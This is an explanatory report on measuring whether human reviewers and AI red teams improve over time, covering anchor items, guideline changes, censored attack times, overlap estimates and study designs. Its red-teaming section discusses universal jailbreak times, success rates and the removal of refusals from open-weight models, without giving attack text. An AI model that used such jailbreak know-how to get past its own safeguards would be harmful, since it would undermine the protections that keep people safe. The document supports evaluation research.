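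Here too, comparing scores on old and new items can show whether team members remember the answers, provided that the laboratory splits its anchor items at random into two halves at the start and holds one back. Joiners have seen neither half, so if they also do better on the half already used, someone may have told them the answers.

### When anchors no longer resemble the work

Reviewers can improve at one kind of judgement and not another. Suppose last year's chatbot invented citations, while this year's cites real papers but misreports their findings. Reviewers who have learned to spot invented citations will do better on last year's anchors, but that skill may not help with current outputs. A single skill score can't represent this difference. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a textbook chapter on measurement, lists this problem, multidimensionality, among the caveats to using the Rasch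 model in AI evaluation.

A laboratory can keep its anchors current by replacing part of them each time:

| Date | Anchor sets in use |
|---|---|
| January | A and B |
| April | B and C |
| July | C and D |

Set B connects January with April, and set C connects April with July. Adding the two changes in skill gives the change from January to July. Testers use such overlaps over much longer periods. *Robust IRT Scaling* (2021) describes using shared questions to link 45 tests from a national licensing examination, held twice a year between 1992 and 2014.

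Errors build up along the chain. If each quarterly link has a standard error of 0.08 and the errors are independent, the total change over two years has a standard error of about 0.23. Keeping a small core of items for the whole period lets the first and last dates be compared directly. Meta similarly tests new versions of its automated judge on a fixed, expert-checked set, alongside the gold items it regularly renews.

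An individual anchor item can also become easier, for example after news coverage of a chatbot mistake. To find such items, the laboratory can check whether any item's difficulty has changed much more than the others'. Liao and colleagues plotted each question's difficulty for earlier test takers against its difficulty for later ones and found no outliers. Donoghue and Sgammato say that when the marking of a question has drifted, testers may have to treat it as two questions or drop it.

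### When a new rule changes the right answer

*PrionNER* (2026), a collection of labelled passages from prion disease research, gives examples of labelling rules that changed during the work. Early on, annotators often marked a whole phrase such as "sensitivity of 61%". Under the final guideline, they had to mark only the number. An annotator who kept marking the whole phrase would have gone from right to wrong without judging any differently.

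The remedy is double labelling, in which independent experts label the anchor items under both the old and new rules before a new guideline takes effect. Suppose the correct label changes for 100 of 1,000 items. A reviewer who kept applying the old rules perfectly would fall from 100% to 90% on the whole set but still score 100% on the other 900. Those 900 items can be used to compare scores across the two periods, though they may be easier than the 100 that changed, because rule changes tend to affect borderline cases.

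A clearer guideline can also help reviewers correctly judge items whose labels haven't changed. To measure this, the laboratory can randomly give half its reviewers the new guideline a week early and test everyone on those items. Suppose reviewers with the old guideline score 80% and those with the new one score 86%. If the team reaches 88% three months later, the guideline accounts for about six of the eight points, leaving two for practice, recruitment and everything else. The laboratory has to run this comparison before the whole team learns the new guideline, because people can't easily forget it.

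When double labelling is impossible, the laboratory should end one series of scores and start another. NCES did not compare marking across years for its 2008 arts assessment, because the scoring procedures had changed, or for its 2011 writing assessment, because pupils took it on computers for the first time.

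## How can a red team's progress be measured when its targets change?

Annotators can judge last year's outputs again, but a red team usually attacks the newest model, and the developer has often fixed the weaknesses the team found in the previous one. A good red team may get worse results each year because its own work has made the targets stronger.

The usual measures of a red team's results all depend on both the team's skill and the strength of its target. The success rate, meaning the share of attempts that get past the safeguards, falls if the attackers get worse or the safeguards get better. In either case, the time to the first success rises and the number of findings usually falls.

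The success rate also depends on how many tries count as one attempt. If each try has a 2% chance of working, a team with ten tries succeeds 18% of the time and a team with 100 tries succeeds 87% of the time. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report on the model, therefore shows for some tests how often the model resists each number of attacks.

### A fortyfold rise in attack time

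The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, records how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. This is a way past a model's safeguards that works for many harmful requests. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares two leading systems released six months apart. For requests about biological misuse, experts took 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak in the first system and just over seven hours in the second. The success rate would not have shown this change, because AISI found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested.

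Both tests covered biological misuse and used expert attackers, and the final attacks worked about equally well. But the experts broke the first system with an attack that was already public, while the second required a new one. The 10 minutes therefore mostly measure how long it takes to apply a known attack, not how well the experts search for unknown ones. AISI doesn't report whether the same people carried out both tests, or whether the same developer made both systems. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a member of AISI's red team, calls attack time "a pretty rough metric" and says attackers have developed more sophisticated methods each time defences improved.

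The result also depends on which systems and requests are compared. Even among the latest models, some take about 30 minutes to defeat and others about five hours, according to Davies. One model took about five hours to defeat on biological misuse but 10 minutes on other harmful requests, so a red team that switched from biology to another subject could appear to have become 30 times faster. AISI cautions that its report shows broad trends and isn't meant to compare particular models or developers.

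Luck also affects the comparison, because AISI gives only one time for each system. Suppose an expert is equally likely to succeed in every hour of searching. The times for two searches against equally strong targets would then differ by a factor of 40 or more about 5% of the time. If ten people searched each target separately, the two average times would rarely differ by more than a factor of 2.5. In AISI's comparison, the second system also required a new attack, which is further evidence that it was stronger.

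More recently, AISI took six hours to find a universal jailbreak for malicious cyber requests in OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The earlier seven-hour figure was for a different kind of misuse, so comparing the two can't show whether safeguards or experts had improved. AISI's tools have also changed. In February 2026 it introduced an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, which could make its red team faster even if no member became more skilled.

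### Separating skill from strength

A simple model of attack time is:

log(time) = target strength − team skill

Adding one unit of strength multiplies the time by a fixed factor, and adding one unit of skill divides it by the same factor. For two tests, this gives:

change in log(time) = change in strength − change in skill

The natural logarithm of 40 is 3.69. If the experts had meanwhile become twice as fast on a fixed target, their skill would have risen by 0.69, the logarithm of 2. The target's strength would then have risen by 3.69 + 0.69 = 4.38, making it 80 times stronger. If the experts had instead become half as fast, perhaps because the best ones had left, the target would be only 20 times stronger. The attack times alone cannot show whether the experts became faster or slower.

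The model assumes that a better team is faster by the same factor on every target. This assumption is unlikely to hold for very weak targets, because any team needs a few minutes to apply a public attack and check the result. It may also not hold if a team gets better at defeating one kind of safeguard but not another.

### Two teams and two models

To separate the two changes, a laboratory would ideally have the earlier and later teams attack both the earlier and later models. These invented times fit the example of a team that doubles its speed:

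| | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier team | 10 minutes | 800 minutes |
| Later team | 5 minutes | 400 minutes |

A red team that attacks only the newest model records the 10 minutes it took to defeat the earlier model and the 400 minutes it took to defeat the later one. If the laboratory has kept the earlier model, the team can also measure the 5 minutes it now needs to defeat that model. The laboratory then knows that the team has become twice as fast at defeating the earlier model, and that the later model takes this team 80 times as long to defeat.

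Measuring the earlier team's time on the later model would test the formula's assumption. If that team needed 4,000 minutes instead of 800, the later team would be twice as fast on the earlier model but ten times as fast on the later one, and no single number could describe its progress.

Laboratories can rarely take this last measurement. Some members of the earlier team will have left, and the rest will have learned from every target since. Even if everyone came back, they would know attacks that nobody had invented when they first worked together.

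Replaying the earlier team's recorded attacks against the new model is only a partial substitute. OpenAI ran a fixed set of adversarial prompts against several models. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8% of the high-risk biology prompts, and the newer GPT-6 Astra refused 97.3%. Both models received the same prompts, so the attackers' skill can't explain the difference. But OpenAI had used AI models to write prompts that would defeat its earlier models, and it warns that it therefore expected those models to score low. Attacks developed against one model will often work less well on another, even if the two are equally strong. Fixed prompts also don't capture how a human team would change its approach after a refusal.

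The laboratory can use a preserved target to measure how much the team's skill has changed, even if only some of the earlier members remain. New members have not seen the target before, so the laboratory can compare their times to defeat it with those of members who have left. Members who stayed are harder to test because they may remember how they defeated it.

The laboratory can split the team at random in January, have half attack model A and half attack model B, and keep both models. In July, each stayer attacks the model they haven't seen. Suppose the January attackers typically needed 10 hours on either model, while in July the stayers need 5 hours and the joiners need 4 on the same models. If the stayers were typical of the January team, they have doubled their speed, and the joiners are two and a half times as fast as that team was. This comparison doesn't show how the January team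 would have done against July's newest model.

### What has to be preserved

A model's name doesn't identify a target precisely enough. SecureBio, an organisation that tests AI models for biological risks, received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early version with its separate biological filters switched off rarely refused requests in a test about evading safety screening. SecureBio reported this to OpenAI and on 6 November received an updated version that refused every such request. A team that started that day would have faced a much stronger target under the same name.

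The laboratory therefore has to keep the model with its filters, monitors and settings, and should also keep the list of harmful requests and the definition of success. OpenAI notes that its scores for older models may come from later versions than the ones it launched.

The attackers' access has to stay the same as well. OpenAI told outside testers of GPT-6 Astra which stage of the safeguards had blocked an attack. The same testers would probably have been slower without that information.

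Outside red teams usually can't store a commercial model, so they depend on the developer to keep the old version running. They can store an open-weight model, whose parameters are public, but AISI found that attackers can easily remove such a model's trained refusals. If every team defeats the target within minutes, it can't be used to tell which team is better. A red team could make the model harder to defeat by running it on a protected server behind a fixed set of filters.

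### Known solutions and shared records

Old targets become easier as knowledge of how to defeat them spreads. A new member who finds the solution in the team's files may succeed in minutes, but this measures only their ability to follow instructions. The laboratory should remove solutions to the test targets from the files and ask attackers whether they recognised the target. It should also keep a few old models that nobody has attacked, though it will have no earlier attack times to compare with for those models.

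General advice in the team's records, by contrast, is a form of organisational learning, because it helps newcomers with future targets too. The laboratory can measure its value by giving the records to a random half of the joiners. If those joiners typically need two hours to defeat a target and the others need six, the records make newcomers three times as fast. The laboratory can then compare the joiners who didn't get the records with earlier recruits who also worked without them, which would indicate whether recruitment has improved.

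Some of what a team learns applies only to one developer. OpenAI reports that working with the same outside organisations on several launches lets testers become familiar with its policies, evaluation criteria and safeguards. Such testers might be much faster on OpenAI's next model but only slightly faster on another company's. Also testing the team on a preserved target from a different developer would help separate general skill from this familiarity.

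### Attempts that never succeed

Some attackers run out of time before they defeat the target. Their results are censored, meaning that the laboratory knows only that success would have taken longer than the time allowed. Leaving them out can hide a large change. Suppose ten people each have up to 10 hours to attack a target:

| | Spring | Autumn |
|---|---|---|
| People who succeeded | 8 | 3 |
| Their average time | 4 hours | 4 hours |
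| People who ran out of time | 2 | 7 |
| Total hours spent by all ten | 52 | 82 |
| Hours spent per success | 6.5 | 27.3 |

The average time among successful attackers hasn't changed. If each failure is recorded as a 10-hour success, the average rises from 5.2 to 8.2 hours, which also understates the change. If the chance of success is the same in every hour, the best estimate of the average time needed is the total hours spent divided by the number of successes. By that estimate, the task now takes this team about four times as long.

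If nobody succeeds, the data give only a lower limit on the average time needed. After 100 unsuccessful hours, the same assumption implies with 95% confidence that this average is more than about 33 hours. The assumption becomes doubtful once attackers have tried all their ideas, because another hour may then add little chance of success. The laboratory should set the time limit in advance, because attackers who can stop when they feel stuck tend to leave the hardest targets early.

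Costs can be censored in the same way. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to get each of four leading models to help reliably with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The costs differed by more than a hundredfold. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000 for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so the true gap between the strongest and weakest models could be much larger. FAR.AI tested all four under identical conditions, so changes in the red team are unlikely to have caused the gap.

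A red team may also find nothing because its access is limited. Four outside organisations found no jailbreak in GPT-6 Astra that met OpenAI's criteria. But OpenAI's own searches, which could draw on the model's private reasoning and internal safeguard policies, found new ones, and the company added protections against them. The outside teams may have been less skilled, had less information, tested the model after OpenAI had fixed those weaknesses, or applied a stricter definition of success.

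### When a team reports fewer findings

When a red team reports fewer findings, the model may be safer, the team may be weaker, or the team may have already found most of the weaknesses in the area it was searching. If a target has 100 weaknesses and a team finds half of the ones it hasn't yet found each month, it will report 50, then 25, then about 12. The team's skill hasn't changed, and the target hasn't improved unless the developer fixed what the team reported.

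Counts also depend on what the team treats as a separate finding. Ten wordings of the same attack could count as ten findings or one. A team that starts merging duplicates will report fewer findings without doing worse work, so the laboratory should apply the same rule to old and new reports.

Planting known weaknesses in a test copy of the model can help separate these explanations. If the team finds 8 of 10 planted weaknesses in spring and 8 of 10 comparable ones in autumn, a large fall in real findings is probably not due to a weaker team. The planted weaknesses have to resemble real ones, or the team may get better at spotting planted weaknesses without getting better at finding real ones.

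### Estimating what remains from two teams' overlap

Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching and marking some animals, then checking how many marked ones appear in a second catch. A laboratory can apply the same method to two red teams that search the same target separately:

estimated total = team A's findings × team B's findings ÷ findings in common

Suppose team A finds 30 weaknesses, team B finds 20, and 12 appear on both lists. Team B found 12 of team A's 30, or 40%. If its 20 findings are also 40% of all the weaknesses, the total is about 50. The teams have found 38 different weaknesses between them, so about 12 remain unfound. With numbers this small, the standard error of the total is about six, so the true number remaining could easily be as low as a few or higher than 20.

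The overlap can also help to explain a fall in findings. In both later cases below, each team reports half as many weaknesses as before:

| | First test | Later test, safer model | Later test, weaker teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team A's findings | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| Team B's findings | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Findings in common | 12 | 6 | 3 |
| Estimated total | 50 | 25 | 50 |
| Share found by team A | 60% | 60% | 30% |
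| Share found by team B | 40% | 40% | 20% |

If the teams have six findings in common, they are still finding the same shares of a smaller total. If they have three in common, the total is unchanged and they are finding half as much of it as before. In practice, the laboratory would need more findings than this to tell the two cases apart reliably.

The estimate is too low when both teams tend to find the same easy weaknesses. Suppose a model has 20 easy weaknesses, of which each team finds 90%, and 80 hard ones, of which each finds 10%. Each team reports 26, with about 17 in common, so the formula gives a total of about 40. The teams have found 35 between them, so the laboratory would conclude that about five remain when the true number is 65. This error occurs even if the teams never communicate, and shared training, records or tools make it worse.

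The estimate is too high when the teams search different areas, for example if one focuses on biology and the other on cyber attacks. It is also too high if the developer fixes team A's findings before team B starts, because team B can no longer find them. Both teams should therefore search the same version and cover the same subjects. If neither team finds anything, the formula gives no estimate.

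An overlap estimate can't count weaknesses that neither team's methods could reveal. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a simulated company network that AISI built to have no way in, using a design that had been through a security review. With their cyber safeguards switched off, both AI models still found a way to break in.

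## What do two laboratories' records of rising reviewer accuracy show?

Google DeepMind and Meta have each published records of human reviewers' scores rising. At Google DeepMind, fact-checkers working without AI went from 75.1% accuracy to 82.7% on the same sentences. At Meta, the net detection rate of people reviewing chatbot conversations (their hit rate minus their false-alarm rate) rose by 0.11 to 0.16 over about four and a half months. Neither laboratory designed its study to test whether individual reviewers were learning.

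### Three waves of fact-checking at Google DeepMind

Jain and colleagues tested whether people and AI check facts better together than either does alone. They took 1,918 sentences from answers Gemini had given to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers from a separate pool judged each sentence, and their majority verdict became the gold label.

The researchers selected the Prolific raters for general competence, not for skill at fact-checking. Sessions lasted an hour, and the first began with a short tutorial and a quiz. The AI rater, a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro with a search tool, checked each sentence up to 50 times. Its confidence was the share of those attempts that reached the same verdict. On 280 hard sentences, its confidence was 62% or less, and its verdict was right only 60.5% of the time.

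The researchers collected unassisted ratings in three waves:

| | First wave | Second wave | Third wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences rated | 1,918 | 611, including the 280 hard ones | 1,918 |
| Rating hours recruited | 800 | 256 | 800 |
| Individual accuracy, all sentences | 75.1% | – | 82.7% |
| Individual accuracy, hard sentences | not reported | 67.3% | 74.1% |
| Majority vote, all sentences | 80.6% or 84.7% | – | 85.8% |
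| Majority vote, hard sentences | 71.3% | – | about 78% |

A caption in the paper gives second-wave accuracy as 69.3% instead of 67.3%, but the lower figure is probably correct. Raters were right on 71.3% of the hard sentences that the AI judged correctly and 61.5% of those it got wrong, which averages to 67.4%.

The main text gives the first-wave majority vote's accuracy as 80.6%, but the appendix gives 84.7%, so the improvement by the third wave was either 5.2 points or 1.1. The last row of the table provides a partial check. When the human majority judged the hard sentences and the AI judged the rest, combined accuracy was 89.3% with first-wave votes and 90.3% with third-wave votes. About 19 more sentences were therefore judged correctly, a gain of seven points on the 280 hard ones. The majority vote improved on hard sentences even though it drew on fewer ratings per sentence in the third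 wave (3.6 instead of 5.3).

If 84.7% is the right figure, the majority vote on the easier sentences stayed at about 87% in both waves. Reviewers would then have improved on these sentences mostly by making fewer scattered individual mistakes, which voting had already corrected. A laboratory that collects five ratings per sentence would therefore have gained much less from the improvement than one that collects a single rating.

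### Assistance that stopped helping

In the second wave, nine other groups rated the sentences with different kinds of AI help. One group saw the web pages the AI had found and the passages it had selected as evidence, but not its reasoning or verdict. Only this kind of help significantly raised accuracy on the hard sentences, from 67.3% to 73.3%. These raters did better than unassisted ones when the AI's hidden verdict was right (79.3% against 71.3%) and no worse when it was wrong (64.0% against 61.5%).

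Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts were correct about 85% of the time when the AI was right, but did significantly worse than unassisted raters when it was wrong. People who saw two opposing AI arguments were correct 64.9% of the time, which was not significantly different from the accuracy of people working alone.

The researchers then repeated the evidence-only condition and let all previous participants join. Individual accuracy was 75.1%, and the majority vote reached 84.5%. Jain and colleagues suggest that practice may have contributed to this result.

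In the third wave, evidence no longer made a significant difference. Judging from the combined accuracies, raters with evidence scored about 75.5% on the hard sentences and raters without it scored 74.1%. Raters who saw everything, including the AI's confidence, scored 70.0%, significantly worse than raters with no help. Between the second and third waves, unassisted accuracy rose by almost seven points while accuracy with evidence rose by about two, so a laboratory that recorded only the assisted score would have missed most of the improvement.

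This pattern makes sense if the third-wave raters were better fact-checkers. Deferring to an AI that is right 60% of the time lowers accuracy more for people who are right 74% of the time than for people who are right 67% of the time. But the pattern would look the same whether the raters had learned or the better ones had come back.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), a later study led by Jain, also found that assistance did little to help people catch the AI's mistakes. The study tested Prolific workers on reading, expert knowledge, fact-checking and spotting deception. On questions where the AI was least confident, seeing its two most likely answers raised people's accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's own 37.7%. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the AI was right, but by only 5.3 points where it was wrong, and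 the smaller increase was not statistically significant.

### Did the fact-checkers learn?

Jain and colleagues attribute the rise to raters' experience with the study's task and with other teams' fact-checking tasks. Practice is a plausible explanation, since someone who took every opportunity could have spent seven hours on the study before the third wave, and people in the wheelchair-access experiment by Laux and colleagues improved within minutes. But the only feedback that Jain and colleagues describe came in the introductory quiz, so raters may never have found out which sentences they had misjudged.

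The study reports neither a comparison of the same people at two dates nor the number of third-wave raters who had taken part before. If the more accurate raters were more likely to return, average accuracy could have risen without anyone learning.

This kind of selection could be large when few workers return, as happened in *Can the Crowd Judge Truthfulness?* (2021), a study of COVID-19 misinformation that recruited workers through Mechanical Turk. Each month from May to August 2020, 100 new workers judged the same set of statements, and the researchers also invited earlier workers back. Of the 300 people who had taken part before August, 71 returned that month. Returning workers were usually at least as accurate as new ones and spent longer on each statement (213 seconds against 140 in August).

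The paper concludes that people learn from experience, and *In Crowd Veritas* (2025), which describes the study, says returning workers should provide better judgements over time. But the study compared returning workers' judgements with other people's, not with their own earlier ones. Returning workers' errors stayed about level from month to month while new workers' errors grew. Careful people being more likely to return would explain this at least as well as learning would.

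The new workers' decline shows that recruits can also differ from one period to the next. On the 24 statements that workers misjudged most often, new workers answered carelessly in 27 of 186 judgements in May and 166 of 220 in August. If the people who joined Google DeepMind's pool between waves differed as much from earlier recruits, in either direction, the average could have moved by several points.

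Jain and colleagues could probably resolve this from their records. They spread first-wave participants evenly across the second-wave experiments, so they must have known who took part in the first wave. They could compare returning raters' unassisted accuracy in the two waves, and compare newcomers in the third wave with newcomers in the first. If the third-wave newcomers were also more accurate, experience with this study could not be the whole explanation.

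### Other explanations for the fact-checkers' rise

The sentences and gold labels were the same in the first and third waves, so easier work can't explain the rise. Chance is also unlikely to explain it, because the first wave had about 10,200 ratings and the third about 6,900.

Some raters may have become more accurate because they had seen the same sentences before. First-wave raters each saw about 42 sentences, only 2% of the total. Even if memory raised their accuracy on those from 75% to 100%, their average would rise by only half a percentage point. The overlap could be larger for the hard sentences, about a tenth for a rater who had taken part in everything, because the second wave drew on only 611 of them. But raters got no feedback, so those who remembered a sentence would often repeat their earlier mistake.

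Raters in the third wave could also join several of its experiments. *Challenges and strategies for running controlled crowdsourcing experiments* (2020) warns that workers who take part in more than one condition can bias a comparison between them. A rater might have learned where to look from the AI's evidence in one session, then worked unassisted in the next.

It is unclear whether raters took more time. One set of counts gives 25.2 ratings an hour in the first wave and an average of 13.0 in the third, or about 2.4 and 4.6 minutes per sentence. Assistance may explain some of this apparent slowdown, because the third-wave average includes the assisted groups, and every kind of assistance made people slower in the second wave. The first-wave rate is also doubtful, because an average of 5.32 ratings on each of 1,918 sentences, divided by the 800 hours recruited, comes to only about 13 an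 hour.

During the second wave, Jain and colleagues offered some unassisted raters double pay for reaching 80% accuracy. These raters took longer over each sentence, but their accuracy on the hard ones was not statistically significantly higher (68.9%, compared with 67.3% without the bonus). This makes it less likely that time or motivation alone produced the later gain of 6.8 points.

Secret use of chatbots would have had to be very common to explain the rise. If the chatbots were as accurate as the study's AI rater, raters would have had to copy about 60% more of their answers in the third wave than in the first. On the hard sentences, copying a chatbot that accurate would have lowered their scores. Even a perfect chatbot would have had to supply an extra 30% of the answers.

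Such heavy use appears to be rare on Prolific. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) matched 408 workers' ChatGPT histories with their Prolific records. The workers had used ChatGPT for 1% of 712,930 submissions, with no detectable increase between December 2022 and February 2026. The study didn't cover other chatbots, and workers used ChatGPT more often on longer and better-paid tasks, so the rate for hour-long fact-checking sessions may have been higher. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) flagged 8% of 50 Prolific participants as using a language model in a short survey, which is still far below what would be necessary.

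The web itself may have become more helpful. In the COVID-19 study, when two workers searched for the same statement, their results had about 64% of websites in common if they searched in the same month and 42% if they searched in different months. New articles or better search rankings could have made some of Google DeepMind's sentences easier to check.

Finally, raters may have changed how readily they answered "accurate". Jain and colleagues report overall accuracy for each wave but not separate rates for accurate and inaccurate sentences. If most of the sentences were accurate, raters who became more trusting would have scored higher without getting better at telling accurate sentences from inaccurate ones. Their scores would also have risen if they chose "can't confidently assess" less often, because that answer counted as an error.

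### Reviewers and an automated judge at Meta

Meta's record has a better measure of accuracy, but conditions were far less stable. Reviewers judged whether a customer's conversation with a business's AI agent had failed and whether the agent had fully resolved the customer's requests. When a conversation went wrong, they also decided whether the agent had failed to use information it had (a model-capability gap) or the business had never supplied it (a knowledge-coverage gap).

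Luo and Gao tracked one agent in one locale. Auditors scored the reviewers and the automated judge against the same labels. Each daily reading covered the previous 14 days. The gains below compare the average of the first 14 readings with the average of the last 14. The reviewers' individual gains can be calculated from the other columns.

| What they judged | Reviewers' gain | Automated judge's gain | Reviewers' lead at the start | Reviewers' lead at the end |
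|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model-capability gaps | +0.16 | +0.55 | 0.48 | 0.09 |
| Failed conversations | +0.11 | +0.28 | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| Knowledge-coverage gaps | +0.11 | +0.17 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Full resolution | +0.11 | +0.20 | 0.24 | 0.15 |

A gain of 0.11 could mean catching 11 more of every 100 defects with no extra false alarms. That would be useful, but the paper gives no confidence intervals, and the 138 daily readings overlap so much that they cover only about eleven separate fortnights.

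Over the next ten weeks the scores levelled off. The reviewers' readings changed by no more than 0.05, while the judge's gain on knowledge coverage shrank by about two fifths. Learning often slows in this way, but scores would also level off if Meta had finished fixing its worst guidelines or moving its weakest reviewers.

### Why Meta's gain has no single explanation

More than 70 reallocations of work followed Meta's gold tests, and these could explain much of the gain. Luo and Gao don't report how many reviewers there were, how many joined or left, or how much work the reallocations affected. If 22% of the work had moved from reviewers with a net detection rate of 0.3 to reviewers with a rate of 0.8, the average would have risen by 0.11. That would account for the whole gain on three of the four measures, even if no reviewer had learned anything.

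After investigations of unusually low scores, the hit rate for failed conversations also rose from 0.58 to 0.80 on one product, and the hit rate for knowledge gaps rose from 0.24 to 0.81 on another. Regression to the mean probably accounts for some of the improvement. The paper gives no false-alarm rates for these cases, so the reviewers may also have begun flagging more items overall.

Meta released new versions of the automated judge during the same months. Reviewers gave their first labels without seeing the judge's answers, which should have kept the judge from influencing those labels directly. But for the final audit, Luo and Gao call the human side the "human co-pilot", and elsewhere they use "co-pilot" for the combined work of people and judge. If the reviewers' accuracy figures include labels that someone settled after reading the judge's reasoning, part of the gain is due to the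 judge.

Changes in the audit samples could matter even more. On knowledge coverage, the judge led the human side by 0.13 in the final set of separate audits, but the reviewers led by 0.29 in the continuous series for one agent. The gap thus differed by about 0.42 between two ways of sampling Meta's conversations, almost three times the reviewers' largest gain. The paper doesn't report how Meta changed its audit samples during the four and a half months.

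Luo and Gao don't explain why the reviewers' labels eventually stopped differing from the audit reference, which made the reviewers' accuracy impossible to measure. The auditors may have begun confirming the reviewers' labels instead of judging each conversation afresh, or both groups may have adopted the same habits through shared guidelines and discussions of disputed cases.

This also casts some doubt on the earlier gain. If the auditors and reviewers had gradually been coming to agree with each other, some of the rise would reflect that rather than better judgement. Meta could check this by having outside experts relabel a random sample of conversations from the first and last months without seeing the existing labels.

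Meta could also run an old version of the automated judge on stored conversations from each month and compare its answers with the audit labels. Because the old version doesn't change, a rise in its score would mean that either the conversations had become easier or the audit labels had moved closer to the judge's way of labelling.

### Rival causes and the records that could test them

The last column for each laboratory assumes that it kept the detailed records its methods would have produced.

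| Rival cause | Google DeepMind: excluded? | Google DeepMind: existing records that might exclude it | Meta: excluded? | Meta: existing records that might exclude it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different people | No | Returning raters' own scores in both waves | No | Audit scores of reviewers present throughout |
| Different workloads | No | Number of ratings by each person | No, with more than 70 reallocations | Dated reallocations and each reviewer's share of the work |
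| Training or experience elsewhere | No | Participation in other teams' fact-checking | No | Dates of each reviewer's training |
| Repeated items | Largely, except on hard sentences | Scores on sentences new to each rater | Probably, because audits used live conversations | Logs of which conversations each reviewer saw |
| More time per item | No | Time per rating in the unassisted groups | No | Time per conversation |
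| Easier items | Yes, the sentences were the same | Not needed | No | An old judge's scores on stored conversations |
| New guidelines | Probably, as no change is reported | Versions of the tutorial | No | Scores on items whose correct labels did not change |
| AI help | Not fully, though it is unlikely to explain the whole rise | Scores of raters who had never joined an assisted group, which would not reveal secret use | No | First labels, made before seeing the judge's answer |
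| Better web search | No | Probably none | Not reported | Records of the business information available to reviewers |
| Changed reference labels | Yes, the gold labels were fixed | Not needed | No | Old answers scored against one version of the labels |
| Greater readiness to give one answer | No | Separate accuracy on accurate and inaccurate sentences | Partly, because the measure counts both errors | Separate hit and false-alarm rates |
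| Chance | Yes, for the full set of sentences | Not needed | No | Number of conversations audited in each period |

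## What study would separate the causes?

Google DeepMind and Meta could answer some of the open questions about their scores from records they probably kept. A laboratory that plans its study in advance can answer more, because it can choose whom to test on each date and randomly assign some of the possible causes.

### Whom to test when people come and go

A laboratory that tests its team every quarter has four main ways to choose who takes the test.

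| Design | Who takes each test | What the laboratory can estimate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated snapshots | A fresh random sample of current reviewers, with no link between tests | The team's average on each date | Learning looks the same as better recruitment |
| Closed panel | The people present at the start, for as long as they stay | Learning among the original members | It leaves out joiners and shrinks as people leave |
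| Rotating panel | Each person for a fixed number of tests, with some replaced every time | The team's average and short-term individual change | It follows nobody for long |
| Open cohort | Everyone currently in the team, under a code that links their tests | The team's average, individual change, and the parts due to joiners and leavers | It needs individual records and a correction for departures |

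Downey and Kenny (2026), in *Repeated sampling of different individuals within the same clusters*, explain that following the same people gives the most precise estimates of change because it compares each person with themselves. Fresh samples give less precise estimates but represent the current population at each date. In simulations for a doctoral thesis, Marsden (2022) found that the results of closed, open and snapshot designs depended heavily on the circumstances and on what the researcher wanted to estimate.

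A closed panel can fail when turnover is high. The DCM-EPIC trial began by following a fixed group of people with dementia in British care homes, but so many died or moved away that the researchers had to add newer residents partway through (Marsden, Surr and colleagues, 2025, *Different types of cluster membership in parallel-group cluster-randomised trials*). An oversight team that loses a third of its members in a year would have the same problem, so an open cohort is usually the best choice.

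The US Current Population Survey, a labour-force survey, uses a rotating panel. It interviews each household for four months, stops for eight, and then interviews it for four more. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Current Population Survey* handbook page, three quarters of the sample is therefore the same from one month to the next, and half is the same as a year earlier. This overlap makes estimates of change more precise, while the rotation limits the burden on each household.

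These surveys also show that repeated questioning can distort the answers. Each month's sample contains eight groups of households, from those on their first interview to those on their eighth. Each group represents the whole country, so all eight should report about the same unemployment rate. But Ahn and Hamilton (2019), in *Measuring Labor-Force Participation and the Incidence and Duration of Unemployment*, found an average rate of 6.7% in first interviews and 5.8% in eighth interviews. They think unemployed people feel some stigma and become less engaged as the interviews go on. Changes in who responds may also contribute. Krueger, Mas and Niu (2017), in *The Evolution of Rotation Group Bias*, found that the gap had widened over time and named rising nonresponse as a likely cause.

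Reviewers may also learn to recognise test items or stop trying on them. A laboratory can measure this by starting to test a random half of each cohort in their first quarter and the other half in their third. In the third quarter, both halves have the same tenure, but only one has taken the tests before, so any difference beyond chance is an effect of testing. New participants can have difficulties too. *A review and evaluation of the use of longitudinal approaches* (2019) mentions a possible "burn-in" bias when firms first enter a business survey. A few practice items would reduce this bias among reviewers.

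### One design, step by step

Suppose a laboratory with an open cohort plans to hire 40 reviewers over the winter.

1. It tests recruits before training, without AI, on items that require no knowledge of its conventions. Differences between hiring rounds on this test indicate changes in recruitment.
2. It draws lots to decide which ten recruits start in each month from January to April. On any later date, the four groups differ on average only in how long they have worked, so comparing them isolates learning from the calendar and from the quality of recruits.
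3. It hides about four anchor items in each reviewer's work every week, or about 50 a quarter, so that changes in ordinary work can't raise or lower the scores.
4. It switches the AI tool on or off at random for some work sessions, which isolates the tool's contribution.
5. When it revises the guidelines, it gives the new version to a random half of reviewers a few weeks early. This isolates the effect of the revision.
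6. When someone leaves, it records the date, whether they resigned or were dismissed, their reason, and their latest scores. These records help it estimate how far departures have changed the average.

In a stepped wedge trial, medical researchers start groups on a treatment on staggered dates until every group has it. *Design, rationale and analysis plan for the Stand Up for Health trial* describes such a trial of a workplace health programme, in which researchers randomly assigned 11 contact centres to five schedules. A laboratory could introduce a training course for existing reviewers in the same way.

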